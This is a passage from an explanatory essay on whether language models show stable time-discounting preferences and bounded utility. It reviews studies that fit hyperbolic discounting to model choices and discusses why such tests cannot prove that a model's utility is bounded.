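Other studies found less consistent preferences. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) fitted the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + κn) to models' choices and found κ below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If the delay n is in days, people give half weight to money about 77 days away, while the models do so only for money more than 200 days away. But the models' preferences were unstable across contexts. Reasoning before answering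 made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most tested models' choices did not fit standard discounting, under which a model should wait more often when the premium for waiting is larger or the delay is shorter.

The models are unlikely to have inherited this patience from γ. When developers discount a language model's rewards at all, they do so per token or per turn, not per day. At γ = 0.999 per token, a reward one minute away would have a weight of only 0.05 for a model that writes 50 tokens a second.

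The answers may not express the model's own preferences. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model had to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller sum sooner. When asked to explain its answer, the model wrote that it had no use for money and had estimated when a typical person would switch. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but imitating people would explain why its answers resemble theirs.

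A low discount rate also doesn't settle whether a model's utility is bounded. Suppose a test covers delays of up to 180 days, and a model's choices fit the hyperbolic formula with κ = 0.005. A fixed discount factor of 0.99644 per day gives the same weight at 180 days, and at 90 days it gives 0.73 where the hyperbolic formula gives 0.69. Noisy answers could easily hide this difference. Yet $1 a day forever is worth about $281 with the fixed factor and has no finite value with the hyperbolic formula.

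### Testing for a ceiling

These fits also assume that value is proportional to the amount of money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues multiply each sum by a weight for its delay, so their formula cannot represent a ceiling on the value of money. They cite earlier work in which language models' attitudes to risk and time were entangled, and other work that steered attitudes to risk. If a model values a delayed payment less because it may not arrive, a test may record this caution as impatience.

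Indifference to larger sums can also be misleading evidence of bounded utility. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small model, $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The model chose the larger sum about half the time, and raising it from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. The order of the options was driving its choices, so this result doesn't show that its utility function is flat above $100,000. Several frontier models, including o3 and GPT-5.4, chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time.

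Even perfectly consistent choices could not prove that an agent's utility is bounded. Suppose a researcher tests every gamble with prizes up to a million points and finds a utility function u that fits the agent's choices. One extension of u stays flat above a million, and another adds one unit of utility for every further point. Both fit the choices equally well, but only the first is bounded. Testing prizes up to a billion would leave the same ambiguity above a billion.

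A model's refusal of a gamble limits only the utility of the prize on offer. Suppose u(0) = 0 and the model prefers 1 point for sure to a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^12 points. Then u(10^12) is less than a billion times u(1). This rules out utility proportional to points, but not utility proportional to their square root, which is unbounded and makes the prize only a million times as valuable as 1 point. The model may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer.

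Accepting a gamble can reveal more than refusing one, because it can show that a model has not inherited a particular bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no future is worth more than 100 times a reward of 1 now. If a model understands and believes the odds, and gives up that reward for a one-in-a-thousand chance of something better, the prize must be worth more than 1,000 times as much to it. Its utility might still be bounded, but the bound would be at least ten times the bound on its training return.
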